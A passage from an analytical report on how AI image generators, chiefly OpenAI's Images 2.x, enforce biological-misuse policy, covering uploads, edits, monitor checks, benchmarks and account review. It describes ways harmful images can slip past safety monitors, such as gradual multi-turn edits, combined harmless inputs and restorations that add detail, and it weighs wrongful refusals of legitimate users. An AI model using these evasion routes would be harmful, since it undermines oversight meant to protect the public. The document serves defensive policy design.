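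One argument for giving accuracy more weight is that a nonsensical diagram may match a forbidden category and still help no one. OpenAI says it has moved its image safety evaluations away from "raw taxonomy-matching" and towards the real risk of harmful output. A developer therefore has good reason to count such a diagram as a minor failure when scoring the monitor, but less reason to show it to the user, because the monitor may be wrong about what is nonsense.

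| Picture | Nearest text class | Question to ask | Decision | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook diagram of a virus with its parts labelled | Low-risk dual use | Is it operational? No, it shows structure | Allow | Blocking it because it names a dangerous virus |
| Public-health poster about symptoms and handwashing | None, or low-risk dual use | Is it operational? Only for protection | Allow | Blocking it because of a disease name or hazard symbol |
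| Film prop, such as a villain's whiteboard | None if the writing is invented | Is the writing accurate and specific? | Allow invented or illegible writing; apply the usual rules to real instructions | Overlooking a real detail because the scene is fictional |
| Infographic on a generic bench procedure, such as labelling and storing tubes | Unclear | Is it specific to a dangerous agent? | Allow the general technique | Blocking school material, or missing a series that adds up to more |
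| Chart of the broad stages of vaccine development | Low-risk dual use | Is it operational? Not without working detail | Allow | Treating any sequence with arrows as a protocol |
| Detailed workflow for modifying or propagating a self-replicating agent | High-risk dual use | Is it operational and specific? Yes, whatever the stated purpose | Withhold, or offer an overview | Refusing a legitimate researcher |
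| Picture that helps with recognisable bioweapons work | Weaponization | Does it have a plausible legitimate use? | Block, whatever its style or accuracy | Missing it because it resembles art or history |

OpenAI generally allowed GPT-4o's image generator to depict violence in artistic and fictional settings, and hateful symbols in educational ones. Context changes what those images mean, but the same approach doesn't work for the film prop, because a correct procedure on a prop whiteboard is as usable as one on a handout. Rules should therefore allow sinister scenery in a fictional setting but not operational content.

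Thinking mode can add researched facts that the user didn't ask for, so the user may not know that a prop in the image contains real information. The monitor therefore has to assess what the finished picture shows, even if the request was innocent.

The bench-procedure infographic is the hardest case because it falls between the published classes. The low-risk class excludes anything that directly enables laboratory work, and instructions for handling tubes do help with that slightly. The high-risk class requires meaningful uplift with a self-replicating agent, which these instructions don't provide. A monitor applying the definitions literally could decide either way. The table allows the picture because any school laboratory can provide the same information, so it gives a novice almost nothing new.

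Written rules won't settle every case of this kind. When OpenAI tested its text monitor, it included cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled these by hand and compared their judgements for consistency. An image policy needs its own labelled examples. Pairs of pictures that differ in one respect would be especially useful, such as the same chart with and without arrows, or the same equipment drawn as a recognisable assembly and as background. If experts disagree about a pair, the rule is unclear, and training a monitor won't clarify it.

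### Whether the policy covers chemical weapons

OpenAI's image cards describe a biological policy but do not specify how far it covers chemical weapons. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI begins with risk in the "Biological and Chemical" domain and gives biotoxins as its example, but then describes safeguards for high capability "in biology" and a "biological risk safety policy".

Biotoxins belong partly to both fields, because living things produce them but they act on the body as chemicals. OpenAI presumably wrote the image policy to cover them, since they are the only example it names of what the test was meant to find. This is little evidence of whether the policy also covers synthetic chemical weapons with no biological origin.

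OpenAI argued in the ChatGPT agent card that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrates on biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category. It kept that category for its three GPT-5.6 text models, treating all of them as High in "Biological and Chemical risk". A shared indicator is reasonable for measuring capability, because a model that is good at laboratory biology is probably competent in chemistry too, but it doesn't work for content rules. Instructions about viruses and toxins give a monitor no clear basis for blocking a diagram of chemical equipment.

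Other rules may fill the gap. OpenAI announced a general ban on weapons instructions for GPT-4o's image generator, and if that ban still applies, a picture with instructions for a chemical weapon would plainly violate it. The published results for Images 2.5 have no biological or chemical category. In the closest one, "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", OpenAI found that violating images got past the safeguards in 2.86% of tests for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, the highest rate in any category for each model. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those tests involved chemical weapons, so the figures give only a rough idea of how well the general rules work.

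There is also less published testing for chemistry. The 2023 tests of DALL·E 3 covered chemical weapons, but OpenAI reports no separate chemistry test for Images 2.5.

A developer writing its own policy should state the chemical scope explicitly. The three questions about operation, specificity and accuracy also apply to chemicals, but the class definitions do not, because "self-replicating" excludes every chemical. The chemical version of the high-risk class would need a different criterion, such as meaningful help in making or dispersing a substance that could cause mass casualties. A first-tier filter like ChatGPT agent's, which checks only whether content concerns biology, would also have to detect chemistry. The examples should include many equipment drawings, since a chemical diagram can convey information through the arrangement of parts and contain few words for a transcript to capture.

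## Covering uploaded images and edits

An image input is a picture the user supplies, whether by uploading it or reusing an earlier one. The picture may contain hazardous content even when the written request is ordinary. A user could write "make this clearer" about a holiday photograph or a page of weapons instructions, and checking the text alone would not distinguish them. The model may read the picture and answer in words, or edit it and return a new picture, and these uses need different controls.

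### Reading a picture and answering in words

A researcher whose experiment has failed might photograph the result and ask what went wrong. A good answer would be troubleshooting help, which the text-based biological rules cover because it is text, but the monitor needs the photograph too. Without it, there is no way to tell whether a reply such as "The one on the left is fine, so repeat the last step with that" is practical laboratory advice.

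OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on 350 virology questions with images, for which the average human score was 40%. Even GPT-4o, an earlier model, beat that average. The agent did not beat its predecessors, even with web browsing and without the usual refusal training. Developers have therefore needed rules for laboratory photographs since at least GPT-4o.

SecureBio, which wrote those questions, also has a Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) on practical laboratory methods. In 2025 its staff gave ChatGPT agent 15 VCT questions that OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually failed and 10 that o3 always got right. The agent got the easy ones right and failed the hard ones, much as o3 had.

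The VCT release of 24 July 2026 has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 open-weight models on the other 107. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one, so random guessing would succeed less than 7% of the time. Experts scored 21.1%, while the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% and Reflection AI's Beam scored 52%.

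These impressive scores don't measure performance on photographs, because Reflection AI left out every question that needed a picture. Those questions make up 62% of the test and are the ones that matter here. The human scores of 40% and 21.1% come from different question sets, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

Being able to read a picture is different from being willing to help with it. OpenAI tested willingness by giving its models combinations of text and image that its policies forbid. It measured how often the model's output was safe:

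| Category | ChatGPT agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Extremism | 99.1% | 95.8% |
| Illicit activity | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Attack planning | 99.5% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| Erotic content | 99.4% | 98.2% |

The test has no biology category, and biology is probably harder than most of the categories it covers because the same laboratory photograph could come from a vaccine project or a weapons project. The test also counts only unsafe answers, so a model that refused to discuss any laboratory photograph would score 100% despite being useless to researchers.

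### Image editing in the GPT-4o addendum

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it advertised that the model could take pictures as inputs and transform them. In the accompanying addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI listed this "image-to-image transformation" among the capabilities that created new risks. Its example of a harmful edit was a photograph altered in a way that harmed the person in it. OpenAI did not discuss uploads of biological material.

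Classifiers checked the text and any uploaded images before the generator started. The strictest rule on uploads at launch barred all edits to photorealistic pictures of children. A classifier sorted uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither, and OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In OpenAI's test, it caught 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of its "child" labels was wrong.

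That rule can work from the picture alone because the picture's subject determines whether the rule applies. Biology has no equally simple category to ban. A rule against editing any picture of a dangerous virus would stop work on textbooks, museum displays and public-health posters, and would still miss images of hazardous procedures that show no virus.

OpenAI tested the whole system on thousands of synthetic conversations, some with uploads and some without. With automated checks alone, the system avoided violating outputs 96.9% of the time and allowed 89.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, these figures were 97.5% and 83.0%. The extra refusals improved safety by 0.6 percentage points but reduced the share of acceptable requests allowed by 6.9 points, which is worthwhile only if the prevented harms are severe.

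For instructions about weapons and other illicit activities, the full system scored 97.7% on safety and 94.8% on accepting legitimate requests, across 309 synthetic examples. OpenAI did not separate conversations with uploads from those without, so the results don't show whether edits were riskier. OpenAI's test on real-world scenarios used text prompts only.

### How an edit could help someone misuse biology

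An edit adds risk if it gives the user more help than the original picture did. Slightly brightening a readable diagram adds almost nothing. The table covers five kinds of edit that could add more.

| Kind of edit | How it could help | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring or clarifying | Makes unreadable instructions usable | Judge the restored picture as if it were new, because the monitor may not have been able to read the original either |
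| Completing or correcting | Supplies a missing part or fixes a mistake, as written troubleshooting would | Compare the pictures before and after, and apply the biological rules to whatever the model added or changed |
| Translating or relabelling | Opens the material to new readers, or ties a general diagram to a specific agent | Apply the same rules in every language, and read both the old and the new labels |
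| Combining several inputs | Turns separate, unremarkable pieces into a working whole | Judge all the inputs together with the request, then judge the result |
| Changing gradually over many turns | Reaches a forbidden picture through small changes | Compare each version with the first picture as well as the last one, and use offline review for changes spread across conversations |

Restoring an image can easily become completing it. A generator cannot recover a word that has disappeared from a scan, so it draws a plausible one, perhaps based on what it learned in training. The model has then supplied information, though the user may see the edit as cleaning. The monitor should treat anything it could not read in the original as new content.

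Better editing makes these controls more important. If quality falls with each edit, fine labels may blur before a long series of changes is finished. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* (2026) reports that Images 2.5 is better than its predecessor at making several edits in a row without losing quality. That accidental limit is therefore weakening, much as inaccuracy stopped being a safeguard after DALL·E 3.

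### Checking the image, the text or both

A developer can check the picture alone, the request alone, or both together. The safety benchmark *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) groups questions about pictures by where the harm lies, and this grouping is also useful for edits. The table shows what each check could achieve if it worked perfectly.

| Where the harm lies | Image alone | Text alone | Both together |
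|---|---|---|---|
| In the picture and the request | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| In the picture only | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| In the request only | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Only in the combination | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

The last row shows why the drawing and the instruction need a combined check. "Add the missing labels" is harmless, and so is a drawing of unlabelled equipment, but the labelled drawing may be operational. Only a model that evaluates both together could predict that before generation starts.

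A combined check can still make mistakes that a separate check would avoid. For example, it might give too much weight to a polite explanation and allow a picture that it would have blocked without one. A sensible rule is to use the request to decide doubtful cases of dual-use biology, but never to excuse weaponization content. The separate checks should stay in place because they avoid such mistakes and take less compute.

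OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction between April and September 2026. For Images 2.0, it described text classifiers for requests and image classifiers for uploads, followed by the safety monitor. For Images 2.5, it added "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to look for malicious edits. It also said the monitor was trained to reason about a prompt's intent, which it had not mentioned in April.

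The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the April monitor already received all the text and image inputs and might have considered them together. OpenAI reports no separate result for the combined check, so outsiders can't tell how much it adds. In both versions, generation stops if an uploaded or finished picture violates the biological policy.

### What the editing benchmarks found

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how systems handle risky edits in general. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents EditSafetyBench, the more relevant one for uploads. It pairs each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 tests. Three of the instructions are for ordinary edits, such as improving the quality or adjusting the brightness. Three are for edits that reduce harm, such as blurring sensitive details, and three are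 for harmful edits.

The instructions were identical for safe and unsafe pictures, so any difference in the system's decisions must come from the pictures. The results below are for Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini.

| Request | Picture | Gemini: blocked | GPT: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe or unsafe | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% |
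| Ordinary | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Harm-reducing | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% |

Both systems reacted far more to the words of the request than to the picture. They allowed ordinary edits to more than three-quarters of the unsafe pictures. When the request was harmful, results for safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point in each system. Alibaba's Qwen editor blocked only 7.2% of harmful requests through its online service, and the downloadable version blocked nothing.

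The main exception was sexual content, where the systems reacted strongly to the pictures themselves. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long development of classifiers for such content. This is encouraging for biology because it suggests that visual checks can work once a developer builds them for a particular subject.

The benchmark has important limits as evidence about biological rules. None of its 11 categories covers biological weapons. The nearest is public health, which includes the treatment, diagnosis and transmission of disease, so a biological policy may need to allow some of the pictures labelled unsafe. The OpenAI model is also from an earlier generation than Images 2.0. The researchers recorded only whether the system allowed an edit, not whether the result was harmful.

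They also concede that refusing to brighten an unsafe picture isn't clearly right, since the harmful content already exists. For biology, the decision to refuse should depend on whether the edit makes the material more useful. OpenAI's published rule is simpler and stricter, because a violating input is enough to stop generation.

A rule this strict would also block someone who wanted to hide the hazardous parts of a diagram before sharing it. Yang and colleagues suggest that systems should allow such harm-reducing edits. This is good advice for a violent photograph but less so for weaponization content, because the model would have to identify the critical details to blur them, and a user who kept the original could see which ones it chose. Someone with a legitimate reason to hide parts of a diagram can black them out with ordinary software.

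The other benchmark, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), tested the case where harmless-looking inputs become harmful in combination. The researchers turned each of 781 descriptions of harmful pictures into four tasks: generating the picture from text, editing one image, combining two images, and reaching the result over four turns. Because the target stayed the same, they could see how the form of the request affected the outcome. The figures are the percentage of attempts that produced a violating result.

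| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edit of one image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combination of two images | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edits over four turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

Models usually failed somewhat more often when given pictures than when given only text. The failure rate rose by between 2.6 and 9.9 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and fell very slightly in the sixth, when Gemini combined images. Three AI models rated each result, and their average scores agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample (a correlation of 0.96).

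Tasks with written answers had lower failure rates, 5.5% to 12.7% for GPT-5 and 26.5% to 36.4% for Gemini. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training is weaker for images. They are probably right, but this comparison is less controlled than the one between editing tasks because the written tasks used a different set of 1,226 harmful targets, which may have been easier to recognise.

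Low failure rates on this benchmark can also be misleading. The open model OmniGen2 produced violating pictures in 55.8% of text requests but only 17.4% of four-turn edits. It may have been safer in long conversations, or it may have edited too poorly to produce the violating picture. If the cause was poor editing, a more capable version with the same safeguards would be more dangerous.

### Sketches, markup and saved images

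Newer tools accept instructions in forms that a check designed for typed requests and photographs could miss. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026) describes the Sketch tool in Images 2.5, which lets users draw with a finger on a touchscreen. An image classifier may not recognize much in a few rough lines, and the model then fills in the shapes and details. The monitor should read any handwriting as part of the request, but the check on the finished picture matters most for sketches. According to ETV Bharat, Images 2.6 can also turn a sketch or a reference image into an animation, so a single drawing may become a sequence of steps.

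Images 2.6 also gave developers markup, the comments that ChatGPT users could already place on part of a picture. A comment such as "fix this" is harmless beside a coffee stain, but it could be a request for troubleshooting beside a step in a procedure. The monitor therefore needs the typed message, the comments and their positions. It also needs an unmarked copy of the picture, since the marks may cover something important.

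A saved reference image may have passed a check weeks ago, under different rules and with a different request. Reusing the earlier verdict on the image alone would save computation and is reasonable until the rules change. But the system has to check the image and request together each time, because the new request may ask for something the old one didn't.

The biological policy for Images 2.5 should cover sketches and comments as well, but OpenAI does not explain how the monitor reads them.

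### Example: a teacher's scanned diagram

Suppose a biology teacher scans a worn textbook page that shows in general terms how a virus enters a cell and multiplies. She asks the system to straighten the page, remove the stains and sharpen the labels.

A check of the text alone correctly passes this request. But it would also pass the same sentence attached to a weapons procedure, because it doesn't cover the uploaded page.

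A monitor that checks only the image has to judge a virus, arrows and a series of stages. A good monitor allows the image because it is an overview with no working detail, but a cruder one blocks it because of the virus's name. The blurred labels make mistakes more likely, and the image doesn't show whether the user wants a cleaner page or additional information.

The content is low-risk dual use and the requested change is cosmetic, so the edit should go ahead. The monitor then compares the result with the scan, because the generator may have replaced a faded label with a more specific one.

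EditSafetyBench gives a rough idea of how often such a teacher might be wrongly refused. The two systems blocked 10.6% and 6.8% of ordinary edits to safe pictures, but those pictures were of sensitive subjects. Yang and colleagues also tried 200 everyday photographs and report that wrongful blocking fell from 14.0% to 3.6% for Gemini and from 11.5% to 0.7% for GPT.

That comparison overstates the effect because the higher figures include harm-reducing edits to unsafe pictures and the lower ones don't. For safe pictures alone, the allow rates in the same paper give wrongful refusal rates of 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT. Even so, a sensitive subject made wrongful refusals at least three times as likely, and this could affect edits to pictures such as a diagram of a virus.

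If the teacher also asks for two missing labels, the model is completing the diagram as well as cleaning it. Naming parts of a virus is still textbook knowledge, so the monitor should allow it. The decision should change if the page is a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus and the missing text gives the conditions that make it work, even if the teacher uses the same words.

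## Enforcing the rules in a running image service

Good rules for requests like the teacher's are useful only if an image service can apply them within seconds. OpenAI runs automated checks before and after Images 2.0 generates an image, along with a slower review of accounts over time.

### The sequence of checks

| Step | What the system inspects | What happens on a violation | What can still get through |
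|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal before generation | The request | The system refuses, and the request never reaches the image model | An ordinary request whose danger lies in an upload or in details added later |
| 2. Input check by the safety monitor | All text and pictures supplied to the image tool | Generation stops | Harmless inputs to which the generator adds hazardous detail from its own knowledge |
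| 3. Generation | Nothing | Does not apply | Whatever the generator draws |
| 4. Output check by the same monitor | The finished picture | The system withholds the picture | A picture the monitor misjudges, or one that matters only alongside pictures from other days |
| 5. Offline review | Conversations and accounts, including the monitor's findings on images | OpenAI may suspend the account | Pictures the user already has |

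Steps 1 and 2 both come before generation, but they may check different text. GPT-4 rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of this rewriting happens in Images 2.0. However, the monitor checks everything "provided to the image generation tool", which would include any detail that another model had added.

OpenAI says it applies the biological policy through the safety monitor, which works at steps 2 and 4. Step 1 enforces "policy" in general, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether that includes the biological rules. The two live checks known to cover biology therefore depend on the same model. The model receives different input each time, so the output check can catch a label that wasn't in the request. But if the model can't identify why a piece of equipment matters, both checks will probably miss it. An operator with enough computing power could use a different model for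 one of the two checks.

### Changes in Images 2.5 and 2.6

The main change to step 1 is the kind of model that checks the request. Images 2.0 used text classifiers, which are typically small models trained on labelled examples to sort text into allowed and forbidden. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes "LLM-based policy checks", in which a language model checks the request against the policy. OpenAI also mentions "safety prompts", which suggests this model works from written instructions.

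A language model that follows written instructions should suit biology. It can check whether the user wants working detail, whereas a classifier trained on many forbidden requests that name viruses may learn to react to the names. If experts find that a rule is unclear, the developer can rewrite the instructions without collecting new examples and retraining. However, a language model usually takes more computation, and a small change in the instructions can alter its decisions in unexpected places, so the developer should rerun its labelled examples after every rewrite.

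It is unclear how much the change helped. OpenAI reports no separate test of the new check, and in its overall test the share of violating pictures that reached the user did not differ significantly from the share for Images 2.0. The difference may also be partly one of wording, since a language model can serve as a classifier. The rest of the published sequence is the same in both versions, apart from the combined check on edits.

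Arab 48, citing the system card, reports that OpenAI added controls for animated GIFs in Images 2.6, some stricter than those for still pictures. This account is second-hand and doesn't cover the biological policy or the order of the checks, so either may have changed since Images 2.5.

Stricter rules for animations than for still images make sense while violations that depend on motion remain hard to detect. An operator could allow a still diagram of a borderline laboratory technique but refuse to animate it. Restricting animation in all of biology would be excessive, because it would also stop a teacher from animating cell division.

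### Thinking mode and safe substitutes

Thinking mode's web searches and sets of up to eight pictures complicate enforcement. If step 1 reads only the user's words, it can't assess facts the system looks up afterwards. The input check should see any of those facts that go into the image tool's instructions, and the output check should see any that appear in the picture. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate check on the web pages.

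The Images 2.0 card describes a check on "the final output image", in the singular. OpenAI adds that under the biological policy "generation stops if any image is detected to violate". Read literally, this means one violating picture ends the whole job, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor also judges the eight pictures as a set.

Thinking mode also changes what happens to a harmful request. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it recognises as harmful. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI described in the GPT-5 card, focuses on keeping the output safe, so the model can answer as fully as the policy allows. In an image service, someone who asks for a detailed workflow for growing a dangerous virus might get a general picture of how viruses multiply.

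OpenAI's figures suggest that this training has a large effect. Before any blocking, prompts designed to break the rules in any category produced a violating picture 22.0% of the time in standard mode and 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to safe-completions. After blocking, about 99% of outputs were safe in both modes, so the main gain was that the checks had fewer violating pictures to block.

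These figures aren't specific to biology, and it is unclear whether they still hold. OpenAI doesn't mention thinking mode in the Images 2.5 card. In that card's comparison, Images 2.0 produced a safe picture for 75.2% of prompts, close to its earlier result in standard mode (78.0%) and well below its result in thinking mode (93.3%). The later test therefore probably used standard mode, and if so, it is weak evidence of how well the newer models substitute safe pictures.

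### Whether to block or answer in general terms

A block works whether or not the generator would refuse the request, because a separate model makes the decision. Its main drawback is that a legitimate user who is blocked gets nothing. Substitution gives that user something, but it depends on how well the model handling the request chooses the substitute. A picture intended as an overview may still contain too much detail, so the output check has to examine substitutes too.

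A simplified diagram offered as a substitute can also mislead, because it may look complete and a student could take it for the full process. A chatbot that leaves out the details of a procedure can say so in the same answer. An image service should do the same by stating beside the picture that it shows only an overview.

A request refused at step 1 never reaches the stage where a model could turn it into something safe, so a very strict first check loses most of the benefit of safe-completions. For dual-use biology, the first check should refuse only clear cases and leave the rest to the later steps.

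OpenAI's rules for text and images seem to differ. The chatbot answers dual-use questions with an overview, but for images, OpenAI says its response to a violation is to stop. A user could get a written overview from the chatbot but nothing from the image tool, even though the tool could have drawn the same overview.

It is better to block weaponization content outright, since it has no useful safe version. For high-risk dual-use requests, the service should offer a general picture or a written explanation instead. It should make this offer once after a block and not keep producing variations, because a user could learn where the limit lies from a long series of near misses.

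### Offline review and suspended accounts

The live checks evaluate one request at a time, but the attacker in OpenAI's threat model returns over weeks or months. Offline review is meant to catch that pattern.

In both image cards, OpenAI says that it uses the same enforcement for biological misuse as it does for text models, and it refers readers to an article for most of the details. This is probably the June 2025 post on biology, which uses nearly the same words. In that post, OpenAI describes what follows a block:

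1. The block triggers automated review.
2. Human reviewers join when needed.
3. If they confirm misuse, OpenAI may suspend the account and investigate the user further.
4. In egregious cases, OpenAI may notify the police or another law enforcement agency.

The automated part uses reasoning models with strong biological knowledge. For images, OpenAI added the safety monitor's analysis to the signals it uses to detect continuing misuse. This matters because the text of an image conversation may contain only remarks such as "make the second one clearer".

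A user might be refused a written laboratory procedure on Monday, ask for a chart on Wednesday and upload a photograph of a failed experiment the following week. Each event has an innocent explanation, but together they justify a closer look. The review system can detect this pattern only if it connects its findings on the images with the text refusal.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether the monitor passes on its reasons or only a verdict. Reasons would help a reviewer tell a wrongly blocked textbook figure from a real procedure.

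OpenAI suspends accounts "in some cases" where it detects "ongoing patterns of misuse", so a single blocked picture doesn't usually seem to lead to suspension. This is sensible because a monitor could often mistake a harmless diagram for a dangerous one. The image cards don't state how many violations make a pattern or over what period, and they don't describe an appeal process. A researcher whose work regularly triggers the monitor can't tell from the cards how close the account is to suspension.

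Human reviewers can examine only a tiny share of the traffic. If the monitor flagged one in 100,000 of the 4 billion pictures made each week, it would flag 40,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or the full working week of about 83 people. Automated review therefore has to select the cases people see, and reviewers can't correct its mistakes on cases it doesn't send them.

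Reviewing difficult accounts also takes two kinds of expertise, because someone has to recognise both an attempt to get around the rules and a scientifically meaningful picture. OpenAI found in its red teaming that most people skilled at breaking safeguards can't judge whether biological output is harmful, and that most biologists have little experience of exploiting models, so it paired the two groups in teams for the most sophisticated tests. OpenAI doesn't say what training its image reviewers have, or whether a person must approve each suspension.

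A review the next day would also come too late to interrupt a user making rapid attempts. According to OpenAI, the faster Images 2.6 model can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so a user could make 100 attempts in ten minutes. A service can respond sooner by temporarily slowing or pausing image generation after several blocks under the biological rules. This penalty is milder than suspension, so it can rest on weaker evidence.

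Suspending an account doesn't remove pictures the user has already saved. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and provenance metadata (a record in the file of the picture's origin), which may help show that its products made a picture found elsewhere. The cards don't say whether the watermark or metadata can identify the account that made it.

### The app and the API

Many people use OpenAI's image models through other companies' products, which access the models through the API, the interface for software developers. If the API's rules were looser than ChatGPT's, someone could avoid the ChatGPT policy by choosing a different app.

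OpenAI's public documents leave some doubt about whether its biological policy covers the API. In its Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 cards, OpenAI applies the policy to all "ChatGPT Images" inputs and outputs. The 2.0 card doesn't mention the API, and the 2.5 card mentions it only in connection with watermarks. However, the safety tests in the 2.5 card cover GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, which OpenAI's developer documentation lists as API models, so the card probably describes safeguards for the API too.

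The one known difference is that API developers can set a "moderation" option to "auto", the default, or to "low", which OpenAI's reference describes as less restrictive filtering. OpenAI may relax only its rules on matters such as violence and keep its biological policy fixed, which would be the sensible design, but the reference doesn't list the subjects affected.

The option dates from gpt-image-1, which OpenAI shut down on 23 October 2026. When OpenAI introduced that model to developers, it said the API had the same safeguards as image generation in ChatGPT, and it also offered the "low" setting. That statement predates the biological image policy, so it can't establish how the policy works now.

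At least one developer has found the API stricter than the app. In the forum post *API Issue*, the developer describes asking gpt-image-2 for six pictures with moderation set to "low". The API returned only an error, although the developer reports that ChatGPT always succeeded. In other cases, the API returned fewer pictures than requested, without explanation. The developer suspected stricter moderation or bad outputs from the model. The difference could also arise because ChatGPT rewords requests before drawing and the API does not.

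One complaint isn't enough to show a general difference, but dropping pictures without telling the user would be a poor way to enforce biological misuse rules. The user would still get the rest of the set, and an honest user wouldn't learn that a rule was involved. The API can return up to ten pictures per request, so the reasons for withholding a whole set apply there too.

Suspending a user is harder in the API because the account usually belongs to a developer whose product may serve thousands of people. Suspending the account would punish all of them for one person's conduct, but leaving it open would let that person continue. Developers can help by attaching a stable, anonymous identifier to each user's requests, so that the service can trace repeated misuse to one person. They can also add their own checks. OpenAI, for example, lets them request moderation scores for both the input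 and the output when generating text.

An operator should let developers adjust rules that depend on taste or audience, such as how much gore a horror game may show, but should not let them relax the biological rules, because a hazardous diagram is equally useful in any product.

### Wider access for vetted researchers

OpenAI gives some researchers wider access to biological help, but it has published nothing to show that this includes image generation.

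The program centres on GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences that OpenAI introduced in April 2026, the same month as Images 2.0. In May, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness. OpenAI's later plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), extends access to government teams, national laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofit organisations with suitable expertise and governance.

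Access comes with monitoring and user controls, and OpenAI can narrow or revoke it. Government partners also work on defined tasks with authorised users, and experts review the scientific output. The approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, as United States policy defines it. The term broadly means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

The plan mentions image generation only in a note that ChatGPT made its cover picture. The image cards include no exception for vetted users and apply the biological policy to "all" inputs and outputs. The October card for GPT-Rosalind-6 has a section on "Trust-based access", but the section's title alone doesn't show that it covers images. Unless OpenAI has an unpublished arrangement, a vetted researcher who uses ChatGPT Images probably meets the same blocks as anyone else.

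This is inconvenient for a vaccine team that can get a detailed protocol in words but not as a diagram, though probably only slightly, since the team can draw the diagram with ordinary software. Restricting image inputs is a bigger problem, because a photograph of a failed experiment may show details that the researcher can't easily describe. An operator that wants to extend access should therefore start with reading laboratory photographs and answering in text.

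If it later includes generated pictures, the exemption should cover only high-risk dual use, with weaponization content still blocked. The monitor would need access to the account's status, or it would keep applying the public rules. The operator should also test the diagrams for accuracy before offering them, because a convincing mistake in a protocol could ruin an experiment or endanger the people running it.

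## Measuring how well the monitor works

Recall is the share of violating pictures that the safety monitor blocks, so it falls when the monitor lets more of them through. Precision is the share of blocked pictures that violate the policy, so it falls when the monitor blocks more pictures that follow the rules. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 pictures.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
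|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Harmless pictures | 46 | 854 | 900 |

In this test, recall is 84 out of 100, or 84%. The monitor blocked 130 pictures, 84 of them correctly, so precision is 65%. The false-block rate, which is the share of harmless pictures that the monitor blocks, is 46 out of 900, or about 5%.

Precision depends on how many harmless pictures the tester includes, but recall doesn't. If the test had 9,000 harmless pictures and the false-block rate stayed the same, the monitor would wrongly block 460 of them. Precision would drop to 15%, while recall would still be 84%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the tester also states the proportion of harmful pictures in the test.

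### The 772-image test

The main published evidence about OpenAI's biological image monitor is a single comparison. For Images 2.0, OpenAI built an evaluation set of 772 images that "fell into this risk category" and found that the monitor's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its similar live text systems, but it gave no figure for either. For Images 2.5, OpenAI made the same claim, again without figures, and did not say how many images it used.

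It is unclear whether all 772 images violated the policy. If they did, the test could measure recall but not precision, because every block would be correct. A monitor that blocked everything would score 100% on both. OpenAI reports a finding on precision, so it presumably also tested harmless images, either among the 772 or in addition to them, but it doesn't say how many.

The number of harmless images in the test could change the measured precision a great deal. Suppose that all 772 images were violating, that the monitor caught 647 of them, and that it wrongly blocked 5% of harmless images. Precision would be 94% with 772 harmless images and 63% with 7,720. The choice of harmless images matters too, since a monitor that allows landscapes can still block textbook diagrams of viruses.

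The size of the set does at least allow an estimate of how precise a recall figure could be. For a recall of *r* measured on *n* violating images, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

OpenAI's text monitor had a recall of 83.8% on hard cases in July 2025. If the same recall were measured on 772 violating images, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 81.2% and 86.4%. If only half of the 772 images were violating, the margin would be 3.7 points. It would also be wider if many of the images were variations on a few prompts, because the calculation assumes the images are independent.

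Scores with a margin of error of two or three points are still useful, so the size of the test is no reason to withhold them. Secrecy isn't a strong reason either, because an attacker learns little from an overall percentage, and OpenAI has published such percentages for its text monitors.

OpenAI also doesn't say who labelled the images or whether the set included uploads and edits. A set of only finished pictures would test the output check but not the harder task of judging an uploaded picture together with an instruction.

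### The text scores behind "comparable"

The claim is only as informative as the text scores it refers to. OpenAI published scores for both tiers of ChatGPT agent's monitor in July 2025. A year later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave recall for the newer text system but not precision.

| Text system | Date | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | July 2025 | 96.0% | 73.7% |
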